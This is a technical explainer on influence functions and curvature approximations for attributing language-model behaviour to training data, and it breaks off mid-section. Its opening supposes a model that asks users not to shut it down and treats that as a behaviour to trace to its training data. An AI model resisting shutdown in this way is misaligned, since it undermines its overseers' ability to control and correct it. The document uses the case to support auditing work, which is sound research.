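# Accurate influence estimates and human-readable structure in training gradients

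## How gradients link a model's behaviour to its training data

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples led a machine-learning model to behave as it does. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for every example takes too much computation when the model is large and there are millions of examples. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the trained model, using derivatives. Statisticians developed such tools in the 1970s and 80s to measure how much a single observation could change a fitted model, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. Each training example receives an influence score, which estimates how much removing or reweighting that example would change a chosen behaviour, called the query.

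*Influence functions*, an explainer for the AI safety community, considers a model that asks its users not to shut it down. The model may have generalised that staying switched on is a good strategy for reaching some goal, or its training corpus may simply contain many texts in which AIs make that request. A list of the most influential training documents could help to distinguish these explanations, provided that a person can read the list and see what the documents have in common. It is not yet known whether the most accurate scores also give the most readable lists. The answer depends on one matrix in the formula for the score.

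### Loss, gradient and curvature

A model has parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Write them all as one long vector $\theta$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ is a single number for how badly the model does on example $z$. For a language model it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text that actually occurs, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

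$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

The gradient of the loss on one example, $g_z=\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, is a vector containing the slope of that loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step the opposite way reduces the loss on that example. If two examples have gradients pointing the same way, a small step that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the other. Rosser (2026), who works with the gradients of 5,000 instruction–response pairs in *Gradient Atoms*, remarks that documents requiring similar computations tend to have similar gradients. This is the reason to expect human-readable structure among gradients.

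How far a step can go before it does damage depends on the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For a function of one variable, the second derivative at the minimum measures how sharply the curve bends upward. With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction, and the Hessian $H$, the table of all second derivatives of the average loss, describes it. The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions that one can treat separately, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. A step of length $t$ from the minimum, along a direction with curvature $c$, raises the average loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2$. A step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 in a direction with $c=100$, but only about 0.005 in a direction with $c=1$.

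### From reweighting to a formula

Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters, and suppose for now that they minimise $J$ exactly. The derivation follows Koh and Liang, with the signs of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*. It starts by giving example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the best parameters become a function of that weight:

$$\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\big[J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\big].$$

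At $\epsilon=0$ this gives back $\theta^*$. At $\epsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's own share of the average, which amounts to removing it.

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so for each value of $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Now differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The first term changes only because $\theta_\epsilon$ moves, and the rate at which $\nabla J$ changes as the parameters move is the Hessian. The second term contributes $g_z$, because the rest of its derivative carries a factor $\epsilon$ and vanishes. Hence

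$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+g_z=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}g_z.$$

This is how the parameters respond. The query is some function $\phi(\theta)$ of the parameters, usually the loss on a chosen output, with gradient $g_q$. By the chain rule it changes at the rate $-g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z$. Multiplying by $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the estimated effect of removal, and since the factor $1/n$ is the same for every example, Sindlinger and colleagues drop it:

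$$\text{influence score}=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z.$$

When the query is a loss, a positive score means that removing the example would raise that loss, so the example supported the behaviour. Koh and Liang instead report the effect of adding weight to the example, which reverses the sign, so anyone comparing papers has to check which convention each one uses.

The estimated effect of removing a group of training examples is the sum of their individual scores, because the same $H^{-1}$ multiplies every gradient. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a total near zero may come from examples that all have little influence, or from examples with strong influences that cancel.

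The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Developers stop training before it converges, and a model with more parameters than its data can determine has directions with no curvature. In that case $H$ has no inverse, as *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also notes. The usual repair is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every curvature eigenvalue before inversion and so replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$. Practitioners also replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues, most often the Gauss–Newton matrix or its relatives K-FAC and EK-FAC, which take less compute. From here on, $H$ stands for whichever curvature matrix is in use.

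### A dot product with a matrix in the middle

Without $H^{-1}$, the formula reduces to $g_q^\top g_z$, the dot product of two gradients. *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, the documentation of the attribution library Bergson, describes influence functions as roughly "a preconditioned gradient similarity search". A preconditioner is a matrix applied to gradients before comparing them. Setting it to the identity matrix, which leaves the gradients unchanged, gives raw gradient similarity, the dot product or cosine of two loss gradients with no curvature correction.

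One can also share the correction equally between the two gradients. A symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive has a symmetric square root, so $H^{-1}=H^{-1/2}H^{-1/2}$ and

$$g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z=\big(H^{-1/2}g_q\big)\cdot\big(H^{-1/2}g_z\big).$$

Half-whitening multiplies each gradient by $H^{-1/2}$, which divides the gradient's component along a direction with curvature $c$ by $\sqrt{c}$. The dot product of a half-whitened training gradient and a half-whitened query gradient equals the influence score. Because the training gradient does not depend on the query, one transformed copy can be stored and used for every query. Half-whitening also lets a researcher compare training examples with each other without a query. Rosser does this by half-whitening the gradients with EK-FAC and then searching them for recurring patterns.

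Unit normalisation is a separate step that scales each gradient to length one, so that only its direction counts and the dot product becomes a cosine. It is used because gradient lengths vary a great deal. Koh and Liang show for logistic regression that examples with a high training loss get more influence. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) normalise because training examples with unusually large gradients otherwise rank near the top for many queries. However, a cosine no longer estimates how large an effect removing an example would have. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compare dot products and cosines, each with and without the curvature correction.

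An example with two parameters shows how correcting for curvature can change the ranking of training examples. Suppose the curvature is 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second, and the query gradient is $(10,1)$. Training example A has gradient $(10,0)$ and training example B has gradient $(0,3)$. The raw dot products with the query are $10\times10=100$ for A and $1\times3=3$ for B, so A ranks first. The correction divides A's score by 100 and B's by 1, which gives 1 for A and 3 for B, so B ranks first. Half-whitening gives the same scores by turning the query into $(1,1)$, A into $(1,0)$ and B into $(0,3)$ before taking the dot products.

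| Score | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 100 | 3 |
| Raw cosine | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| Influence score | 1 | 3 |
| Cosine after half-whitening | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The corrected order is the right one for predicting what retraining would do. Per unit of extra weight, A shifts the first parameter by only 0.1, because the average loss rises steeply in that direction. B shifts the second parameter by 3, because the loss rises only gently there. Multiplying each shift by the query's slope for that parameter gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 for A and 1 × 3 = 3 for B, so B has the larger effect on the query. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points.

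In the last row of the table, however, unit normalisation removes B's lead and leaves a tie. B led only because its gradient was long in a low-curvature direction. A damping constant a little above 2 would put A back in front. Steps like these may seem routine, but they can change which example a reader sees first.

Koh and Liang found the same effect in real data. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images by their influence on a test image of a 7. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative. As a result, every training 7 looked helpful and every 1 looked harmful when the scores left out the inverse Hessian. This division by class was easy to read but wrong, because many of the harmful training images were 7s that the model treated as very different from the test image.

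### Groups that a person would recognise

A semantic grouping is a set of training examples that a person would group together. Several kinds appear in the literature, and which kinds are relevant may depend on the audit.

The simplest human-readable structure is class, the label in a classification problem. Hanawa and colleagues propose a test in which the training example most similar to a query should have the label that the model predicted for the query. In a stricter version, the two should also share a subclass hidden from the model. For example, if a model sorts pictures only into animals and vehicles, a picture of a frog poorly explains why it called a cat an animal.

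Task type is what the model has to do with its input, while topic is what a text is about. The clearest patterns that Rosser found were short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. These patterns followed how the model responds, and cut across subjects such as science or history. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, use "thematic" for something closely related to topic, the concept that a sample expresses, whatever its wording.

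Surface form covers grammar, layout and stock phrasing. Sindlinger and colleagues group sentences by grammatical pattern, such as those with reflexive pronouns like "himself". Rosser found separate patterns for bulleted and numbered lists.

These groupings overlap. A grammar exercise about the French Revolution, set out as a numbered list, belongs to a task type, a topic and a surface form, and its gradient mixes contributions from all three. A correction that weakens one grouping may therefore bring out another. Chang and colleagues relied on this when tracing facts. They found that the top results largely mimicked the question's template, so they built their correction matrix partly from the gradients of the queries to shrink whatever was common to the whole task.

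### Does the correction remove what groups share?

The worry arises because curvature accumulates in directions that many examples use, and $H^{-1}$ shrinks those directions most. A small regression in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025), used there for another purpose, shows how curvature accumulates. All but one of the training examples lie along the first axis, and the other lies along the second. Apart from a small constant, the curvature along the first axis is the sum of the squared inputs of all the examples on it, while the curvature along the second is the square of one input. If the members of a class resemble each other mainly along a high-curvature direction, the correction shrinks their similarity. If that direction is common to the whole dataset, shrinking it could instead uncover smaller groups.

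The Hessian correction that makes influence scores predictive may also remove the directions that semantic groups share. Two papers nevertheless give good reason to use it. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in small digit classifiers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that keeping only the high-curvature directions made scores worse at predicting the results of retraining, so a good part of the useful signal lies in low-curvature directions, which raw similarity gives little weight.

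Published claims conflict on whether correcting for curvature makes influence results more readable. Hanawa and colleagues found that the cosine of raw gradients did best at returning examples of the right class and subclass, and that plain influence functions did poorly. Bacha and George saw raw cosines pick visually similar images where influence functions often picked outliers, and write that removing curvature "tends to yield more coherent attribution scores and explanations". Rosser argues instead that without the correction, high-curvature directions dominate and obscure semantic structure. Dixon and colleagues also favour the correction, arguing that it ranks examples specific to a concept above those that would disturb the model broadly. Rosser's claim is a reason for a design choice and Dixon and colleagues argue from the formula, so both claims are weaker evidence than a direct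 comparison.

Some of the conflict arises because Bacha and George compare a normalised raw score with an unnormalised influence score, so the two differ in both normalisation and curvature correction. But results still conflict when both scores are normalised. In the tests by Hanawa and colleagues, which used class labels, normalising the corrected score closed much of its gap with the raw cosine, but the raw cosine stayed ahead. Sindlinger and colleagues normalised every score and varied only the curvature matrix, in language models that they trained themselves. They found that the raw cosine was consistently the weakest at finding sentences with the right grammatical pattern or the right fact.

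## Gauss–Newton, K-FAC and EK-FAC

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 100 million parameters, roughly the size Sindlinger and colleagues trained, that is $10^{16}$ entries, or about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting a matrix also takes time that grows with the cube of its width, so nobody inverts the full Hessian of a language model.

Besides being large, the Hessian of a model that has not converged may have negative eigenvalues, along directions in which the loss curves downward. Dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the influence score. Damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue, does not reliably help. If an eigenvalue is −0.09 and the damping constant is 0.1, their sum is 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies that direction's contribution by 100.

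Researchers therefore use a series of approximations, each of which discards something.

### From the Hessian to Gauss–Newton

A network turns an input into outputs, and the loss turns those outputs into a single number. In a language model the outputs are scores, one for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With one parameter $\theta$, one output $u(\theta)$ and a loss $\phi(u)$, differentiating twice gives

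$$\frac{d^2\phi}{d\theta^2}=\phi''(u)\,u'(\theta)^2+\phi'(u)\,u''(\theta).$$

The first term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the output. The second comes from the curvature of the network itself. The same split holds with many parameters and outputs, and Hong and colleagues write it as $H=G+R$, where

$$G=\frac1n\sum_i D_i^\top C_i D_i,\qquad R=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial u_{ik}}\,\nabla_\theta^2u_{ik}.$$

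Here $u_{ik}$ is output $k$ on example $i$, $D_i$ holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $C_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN), and the approximation keeps $G$ and drops $R$. The usual loss for language models is convex in the model's outputs, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. It can have zero eigenvalues, but any amount of damping makes these positive.

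The error in this approximation depends on the size of $R$. Every term in $R$ is multiplied by the slope of the loss at an output, so $R$ is close to zero if the model fits every training example almost perfectly. It is also small in very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with the parameters during training. In networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, $R$ is zero for any two weights in the same layer but can be nonzero for weights in different layers. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with the network $u=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, whose second derivative with respect to either weight alone is zero, but whose mixed derivative is not.

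Large language models don't clearly meet any of these conditions. The 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues finished training with an average loss of 1.77 per token on held-out text, which is far from a perfect fit. Its activation function is also smooth. However, the terms of $R$ can cancel even when none is small. If each token follows a given context as often as the model predicts, the slopes at the outputs average to zero over those tokens, and so does $R$. A well-calibrated model may therefore have a small $R$ despite a large loss.

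Using $G+\lambda I$ also changes what the score estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains the damped score as a more local measure of influence. One example gets extra weight, starting from the trained parameters, whether or not they are at a minimum, and any movement of the model's outputs or parameters from their starting values is penalised. The damped Gauss–Newton formula gives the rate at which the parameters respond to the extra weight. This rate is well defined even for a network that never converged, but it is not the same as the effect of retraining from scratch.

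### Two versions of the Fisher matrix

$G$ still contains second derivatives of the loss. For a model with softmax outputs, one can avoid computing them, because $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix, which needs only gradients:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)^\top\big].$$

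To estimate $F$, one runs the model on real training text but samples each label $\hat y$, the token to be predicted, from the model's own probabilities. Grosse and colleagues call the resulting gradients pseudo-gradients to distinguish them from gradients on the actual data. The equality also requires summing the loss over tokens rather than averaging it.

Using the actual training labels gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which is the average of $g_zg_z^\top$ over the training examples. Suppose a model answering a yes/no question gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The slope of the loss with respect to its single output logit is −0.1 if the label is "yes" and 0.9 if the label is "no", and the squares of these slopes are 0.01 and 0.81. Weighting the squares by the model's own probabilities gives $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$, which equals the curvature of the loss. The empirical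 Fisher uses whichever label is in the data, so it gives 0.01 for an example labelled "yes" and 0.81 for one labelled "no". It therefore understates the curvature when the model fits the label well and overstates it when the model gave the label a low probability.

Papers use the name "Gauss–Newton" for different matrices. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) uses "generalized Gauss-Newton" for the version with training labels, and Chang and colleagues call a matrix of that type a Gauss–Newton approximation. Grosse and colleagues use the name only for the version with sampled labels, as this report does.

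The choice between the empirical and sampled-label Fisher also affects groupings. The empirical Fisher is computed from the training gradients themselves. If it is invertible and no damping is used, half-whitening with it makes the gradients' average squared size equal in every direction, which removes whatever made one direction stand out across the dataset. Half-whitening with the sampled-label Fisher equalises the pseudo-gradients instead, so some differences in size among the real gradients remain.

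### One block per layer

$G$ is as large as $H$, so the next step is to keep only the square blocks along $G$'s diagonal, one for each layer's weight matrix, and set everything else to zero. Each block can then be inverted separately.

The discarded entries describe pairs of weights in different layers. An entry is large when changing one weight moves the model's outputs in much the same way as changing the other, so without these entries the approximation ignores that a change in one layer can substitute for a change in another. Hong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that these off-diagonal blocks become small relative to the diagonal ones as the number of output classes grows, which is encouraging for language models, whose vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens. But the result covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation, and in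 Hong and colleagues' own classifiers the links between layers grew stronger with depth.

Leaving out the links between layers has a practical benefit, because the influence score becomes a sum of one score per layer. Grosse and colleagues use these scores to see which parts of a network carry a document's influence. They find that the middle layers tend to hold the more abstract patterns, while the upper and lower layers stay closer to the wording.

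One block is still far too big. In Chang and colleagues' largest model, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its block has about $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries.

### K-FAC

Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, found a way to shrink the blocks, which they devised to speed up training. It relies on the form of a linear layer's gradient. Such a layer takes an input activation $a$ and computes $s=Wa$. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$, the output gradient. Since $s_j=\sum_iW_{ji}a_i$, the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ affects the loss only through $s_j$, and

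$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ji}}=\delta_j\,a_i.$$

The whole gradient is therefore the outer product $\delta a^\top$, a table in which every entry is one output gradient times one activation. A layer with 67 million weights has a gradient made from only 4,096 + 16,384 numbers. Written as a vector, the gradient is the Kronecker product $a\otimes\delta$, which lists $\delta$ times each entry of $a$ in turn.

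Each entry of the layer's block is an average of four numbers multiplied together, two activations and two output gradients. K-FAC replaces that average with a product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_ia_{i'}\delta_j\delta_{j'}]\approx\mathbb{E}[a_ia_{i'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\delta_{j'}],\qquad\text{or}\qquad G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S,$$

where $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $S=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$. The replacement is exact if activations and output gradients are statistically independent. In the example above, $A$ and $S$ together have about 285 million entries, and $(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so only the two small matrices need inverting. Applying the inverse to a gradient, arranged as a matrix $V$ with the same shape as $W$, means computing $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. Half-whitening uses $S^{-1/2}VA^{-1/2}$.

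Independence is a strong assumption. An input may be active only on the examples where a particular output still has a large error. K-FAC keeps the average strength of the input and of the error, but loses the fact that they occur together.

K-FAC needs a further assumption for transformers, because the same weights process every token in a text and a document's gradient is therefore a sum of outer products, one per token. Grosse and colleagues fit $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, which they note suits some directions better than others. Curvature grows in proportion to $T$ if the contributions of $T$ tokens are independent, and to $T^2$ if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammatical roles would be close to the first case, while directions related to a document's overall topic would show correlations over long distances. If so, K-FAC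 could underestimate curvature along topic directions by a factor of up to 512 in a text of 512 tokens, and would give topic more weight in the scores than the Gauss–Newton matrix would. They report no measurement of this effect, but it might make a cruder approximation give more topical results.

### EK-FAC

$A\otimes S$ is symmetric, so its eigenvectors are perpendicular. Each one pairs an eigenvector of $A$, a pattern of inputs, with an eigenvector of $S$, a pattern of outputs. Its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. When activations and output gradients depend on each other, this product is an inaccurate estimate of the curvature along that eigenvector.

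George and colleagues correct it by measurement. EK-FAC keeps the K-FAC eigenvectors, makes another pass over the data, and records the average squared size of the gradient along each one:

$$\Lambda_{kk}=\mathbb{E}\big[(q_k^\top g)^2\big],$$

where $q_k$ is the $k$-th eigenvector and $g$ is the layer's gradient, or its pseudo-gradient when the target is the Gauss–Newton matrix. For transformers, Grosse and colleagues use the exact gradient summed over tokens in this step, so the measured values include the correlations between tokens that K-FAC missed.

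George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC's eigenvalues give the smallest sum of squared errors over the entries of the true block for these eigenvectors, so by this measure EK-FAC is never further from the block than K-FAC. They warn that this does not guarantee an accurate inverse, which is what influence functions need. Estimating an eigenvalue of 100 as 101 adds 1 to the squared error but barely changes the inverse. Estimating 0.01 as 0.02 adds only 0.0001 but halves the weight of that direction in the score.

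A layer with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that the training data contain three kinds of example:

| Share of examples | Input activation $a$ | Output gradient $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| One half | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| One quarter | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| One quarter | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |

The inputs and output gradients are dependent because the second output has a gradient only when the second input is active. The averages are $A=\mathrm{diag}(5,2)$ and $S=\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$. Their off-diagonal entries are zero because the positive and negative cases cancel. Each K-FAC eigenvector therefore corresponds to one of the four weights, so we can compare its eigenvalue with the measured average of that weight's squared gradient.

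| Weight | K-FAC eigenvalue | EK-FAC eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 2 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8 |

K-FAC gives the highest curvature, 10, to the weight from input 1 to output 2, because input 1 and the gradient at output 2 are both large on average. The measured value is only 2, because input 1 is strongest on exactly those examples where output 2 has no gradient. K-FAC underestimates the curvature for the weight from input 2 to output 2, giving 4 rather than 8. Dividing by the K-FAC values shrinks a gradient component on the first weight to a tenth of its raw size and one on the second to a quarter, while EK-FAC shrinks them to a half and an eighth. This kind of error can reverse the ranking of two training examples.

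EK-FAC has now repaired all four eigenvalues for these directions, but the directions themselves are wrong. With the weights in the order of the table, the true matrix is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5&0&0&2\\0&2&2&0\\0&2&2&0\\2&0&0&8\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 9, 4, 4 and 0. Consider the two middle weights. Their gradients are equal on every example, so the curvature is 4 when both weights move together and 0 when they move in opposite directions. EK-FAC gives a curvature of 2 in both cases. Without damping, the part of a training example's score that runs through these two weights therefore comes out twice as large as it should. Re-measuring can't fix this. Moving both weights together combines two input–output pairings, whereas every eigenvector available to K-FAC and EK-FAC contains only one.

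It is less clear how much the eigenvalue correction matters in practice. In most of their small classifiers, Hong and colleagues attribute the largest share of K-FAC's approximation error to the eigenvalues. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, for a language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. They used only 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical pattern, and their scores included damping, which evens out differences between small eigenvalues. Their training examples were also single sentences, which are too short for correlations between distant tokens to build up much, so the agreement may not extend to long documents.

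EK-FAC also needs a lot of memory. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, it stores two sets of eigenvectors and the new eigenvalues, which together contain 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights. For their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues split the matrices within each layer into still smaller blocks. They also compute influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and treat the attention layers as fixed. Even so, EK-FAC remains a common choice. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on four open-weight language models with one to seven billion parameters.

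### Projecting the gradients first

Compressing the gradients before estimating any curvature takes less computation. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that maps it to a much shorter vector. Random projections approximately preserve dot products, so a similarity search can use the short vectors instead of the long ones. For a model with 300 million weights and projected vectors of 1,024 numbers, the random matrix would take more than a terabyte to store, so the TRAK software generates it in pieces.

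TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, builds on this approach. It first divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, which the optimiser estimated during training. This reduces the effect of individual parameters with unusually large gradients before compression mixes the parameters together. TrackStar then groups the layers into eight sets, separates attention from multilayer perceptron weights, and compresses each of the resulting 16 gradient matrices to 64 × 64 numbers by multiplying it by a small random matrix on each side. This reduces an example's gradient from billions of entries to 65,536.

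For each of the 16 parts, TrackStar computes the second-moment matrix $M$ of the compressed training gradients, which measures how strongly they vary along each direction. Each $M$ is only 4,096 × 4,096, small enough to handle exactly. If $v$ holds the optimiser's estimates of the squared gradient entries and $P$ is the random projection, the result is

$$\tilde g_z=M^{-1/2}P\,\frac{g_z}{\sqrt v},\qquad \text{score}=\cos(\tilde g_q,\tilde g_z).$$

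This is half-whitening followed by unit normalisation, with the queries' gradients also contributing to $M$ in the full method.

Unlike K-FAC, TrackStar measures whole gradients, so it does not assume that activations and output gradients are independent. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each set covers four consecutive layers, so it also keeps some links between neighbouring layers. However, it loses resolution and uses the training labels, so $M$ is a compressed empirical Fisher.

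Losing resolution matters more for influence scores than for plain similarity. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that preserving dot products does not by itself preserve influence, because the score depends on an inverse. In the extreme case where the projection reduces every gradient to a single number, the inverse correction divides every score by the same constant and cannot change the order of the examples. With more dimensions, the correction can distinguish more directions, but each compressed coordinate still mixes steep and shallow directions from the original space, and the steep ones can dominate.

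One can also combine the two approaches by half-whitening with K-FAC or EK-FAC in the full space and then projecting the result for storage. Sindlinger and colleagues compared this with a faster version that merges K-FAC whitening and projection into one operation, and the rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.97. They also tried Grosse and colleagues' memory-saving technique, which stores simplified query gradients and leaves the training gradients uncompressed. Its rankings correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75. In this small test, the compression method changed the rankings of training examples much more than the eigenvalue correction did.

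### Solving instead of inverting

Influence functions don't need the inverse matrix as such. They need the vector $x=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_q$, whose dot product with each training gradient gives the score. An iterative solver starts with a guess for $x$ and repeatedly corrects it:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)x-g_q\big].$$

The bracketed expression is the remaining error in the equation that $x$ should satisfy, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Automatic differentiation can multiply $G$ by a vector without forming $G$. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of data. Koh and Liang used a solver of this kind called LiSSA, which does not need K-FAC's assumptions and approaches the right answer with enough steps.

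The solver can need many steps because it is stable only if $\alpha$ is less than one divided by the sum of the largest curvature and the damping constant. If the curvatures are 100 and 1 and damping is negligible, $\alpha$ has to stay below 0.01. The solver then converges almost immediately in the direction with curvature 100, but in the other direction it removes only about 1% of the remaining error per step and needs about 460 steps to remove 99% of it. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, stopping after $N$ steps is approximately the same as adding $1/(\alpha N)$ to the damping constant. For example, a solver with $\alpha=0.01$ that stops after 1,000 steps behaves approximately as if the damping constant were larger by 0.1.

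That paper introduces ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to even out the rates of progress. Before each correction, ASTRA multiplies the error by the damped inverse of the EK-FAC matrix $P_{\text{EK}}$:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,(P_{\text{EK}}+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)x-g_q\big],$$

where $\tilde\lambda$ is a separate damping constant for the EK-FAC matrix. Steps become larger in directions that EK-FAC identifies as shallow and smaller in those it identifies as steep. Starting from $x=0$, with $\alpha=1$ and $\tilde\lambda=\lambda$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. The later steps correct that answer using $G$ itself, including the links between layers and the combinations of weights that EK-FAC can't represent. An inaccurate EK-FAC matrix slows the process down but does not change the solution it is heading for. In the paper's tests ASTRA usually converged in fewer than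 200 steps, whereas the plain solver can take thousands.

ASTRA corrects the errors introduced by the block, Kronecker and eigenvector approximations, but it still solves for $G$ rather than $H$, so it omits $R$. It also has to run again for every new query. It therefore suits explaining a few chosen behaviours accurately, but it does not produce a half-whitened copy of the training gradients that a researcher could store and search for groups. Producing one still requires either EK-FAC, with its imperfect eigenvectors, or a compressed matrix like TrackStar's.

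## Does better curvature give more accurate influence scores?

Counterfactual accuracy is how well influence scores predict the effect of retraining the model on changed data. Tests can measure this effect in a single training run, as an average over many runs, or by slightly adjusting the existing model. A score may do well on one test and badly on another.

### Leaving out one example

The most literal test of an influence score is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one training example, trains the model again, and compares the resulting change on the query with the score. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found a correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss of 0.999 for logistic regression and 0.03 for a multilayer perceptron, a network of a few fully connected layers.

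In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi concluded that influence estimates in neural networks are often "fragile" and "erroneous". By Bae and colleagues' account, the three argued that how well the estimates agree with leave-one-out retraining depends heavily on the network's width and depth, the penalty for large parameters, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and the choice of test example.

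Part of the trouble is that the test is noisy. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. Suppose that a new random seed typically shifts the query loss by 0.05, while removing one example shifts it by 0.0005. Averaging over $R$ runs with the example and $R$ runs without it leaves noise of about $0.05\sqrt{2/R}$ in the difference. It would take 20,000 runs of each kind to reduce the noise to the size of the effect. With one run of each kind, even a perfect influence score would show almost no correlation with the measured difference in loss.

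Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, respond by treating a trained model as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. The dataset determines this distribution, and attribution should predict how it changes when an example is removed. Most researchers look only at its average. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A different point had the largest effect on the average. A developer who looks only at the average may therefore miss the examples responsible for a behaviour that appears in only some training runs.

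### Random subsets and many seeds

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) makes the effect larger and the noise smaller. One draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, usually half of it each time, and trains on each subset with several seeds $\xi$. If $\tau(z)$ is the influence score of example $z$ and $\phi$ is the loss on the query, then

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\phi(\theta(S_j,\xi))\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\notin S_j}\tau(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

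where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. The first list contains the average loss after retraining on each subset. The second contains the predictions, each of which adds up the scores of the examples left out. (Papers often sum over the examples kept and choose the sign to match, which gives the same ranking.) An LDS of 1 means that the scores put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that they do no better than chance.

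If the effects of single examples add up, the effects of random halves of a dataset of $n$ examples vary about $\sqrt n/2$ times as much as those of single examples. For 1,617 examples, that is about 20 times as much. Averaging over 50 seeds cuts the noise by a further factor of seven.

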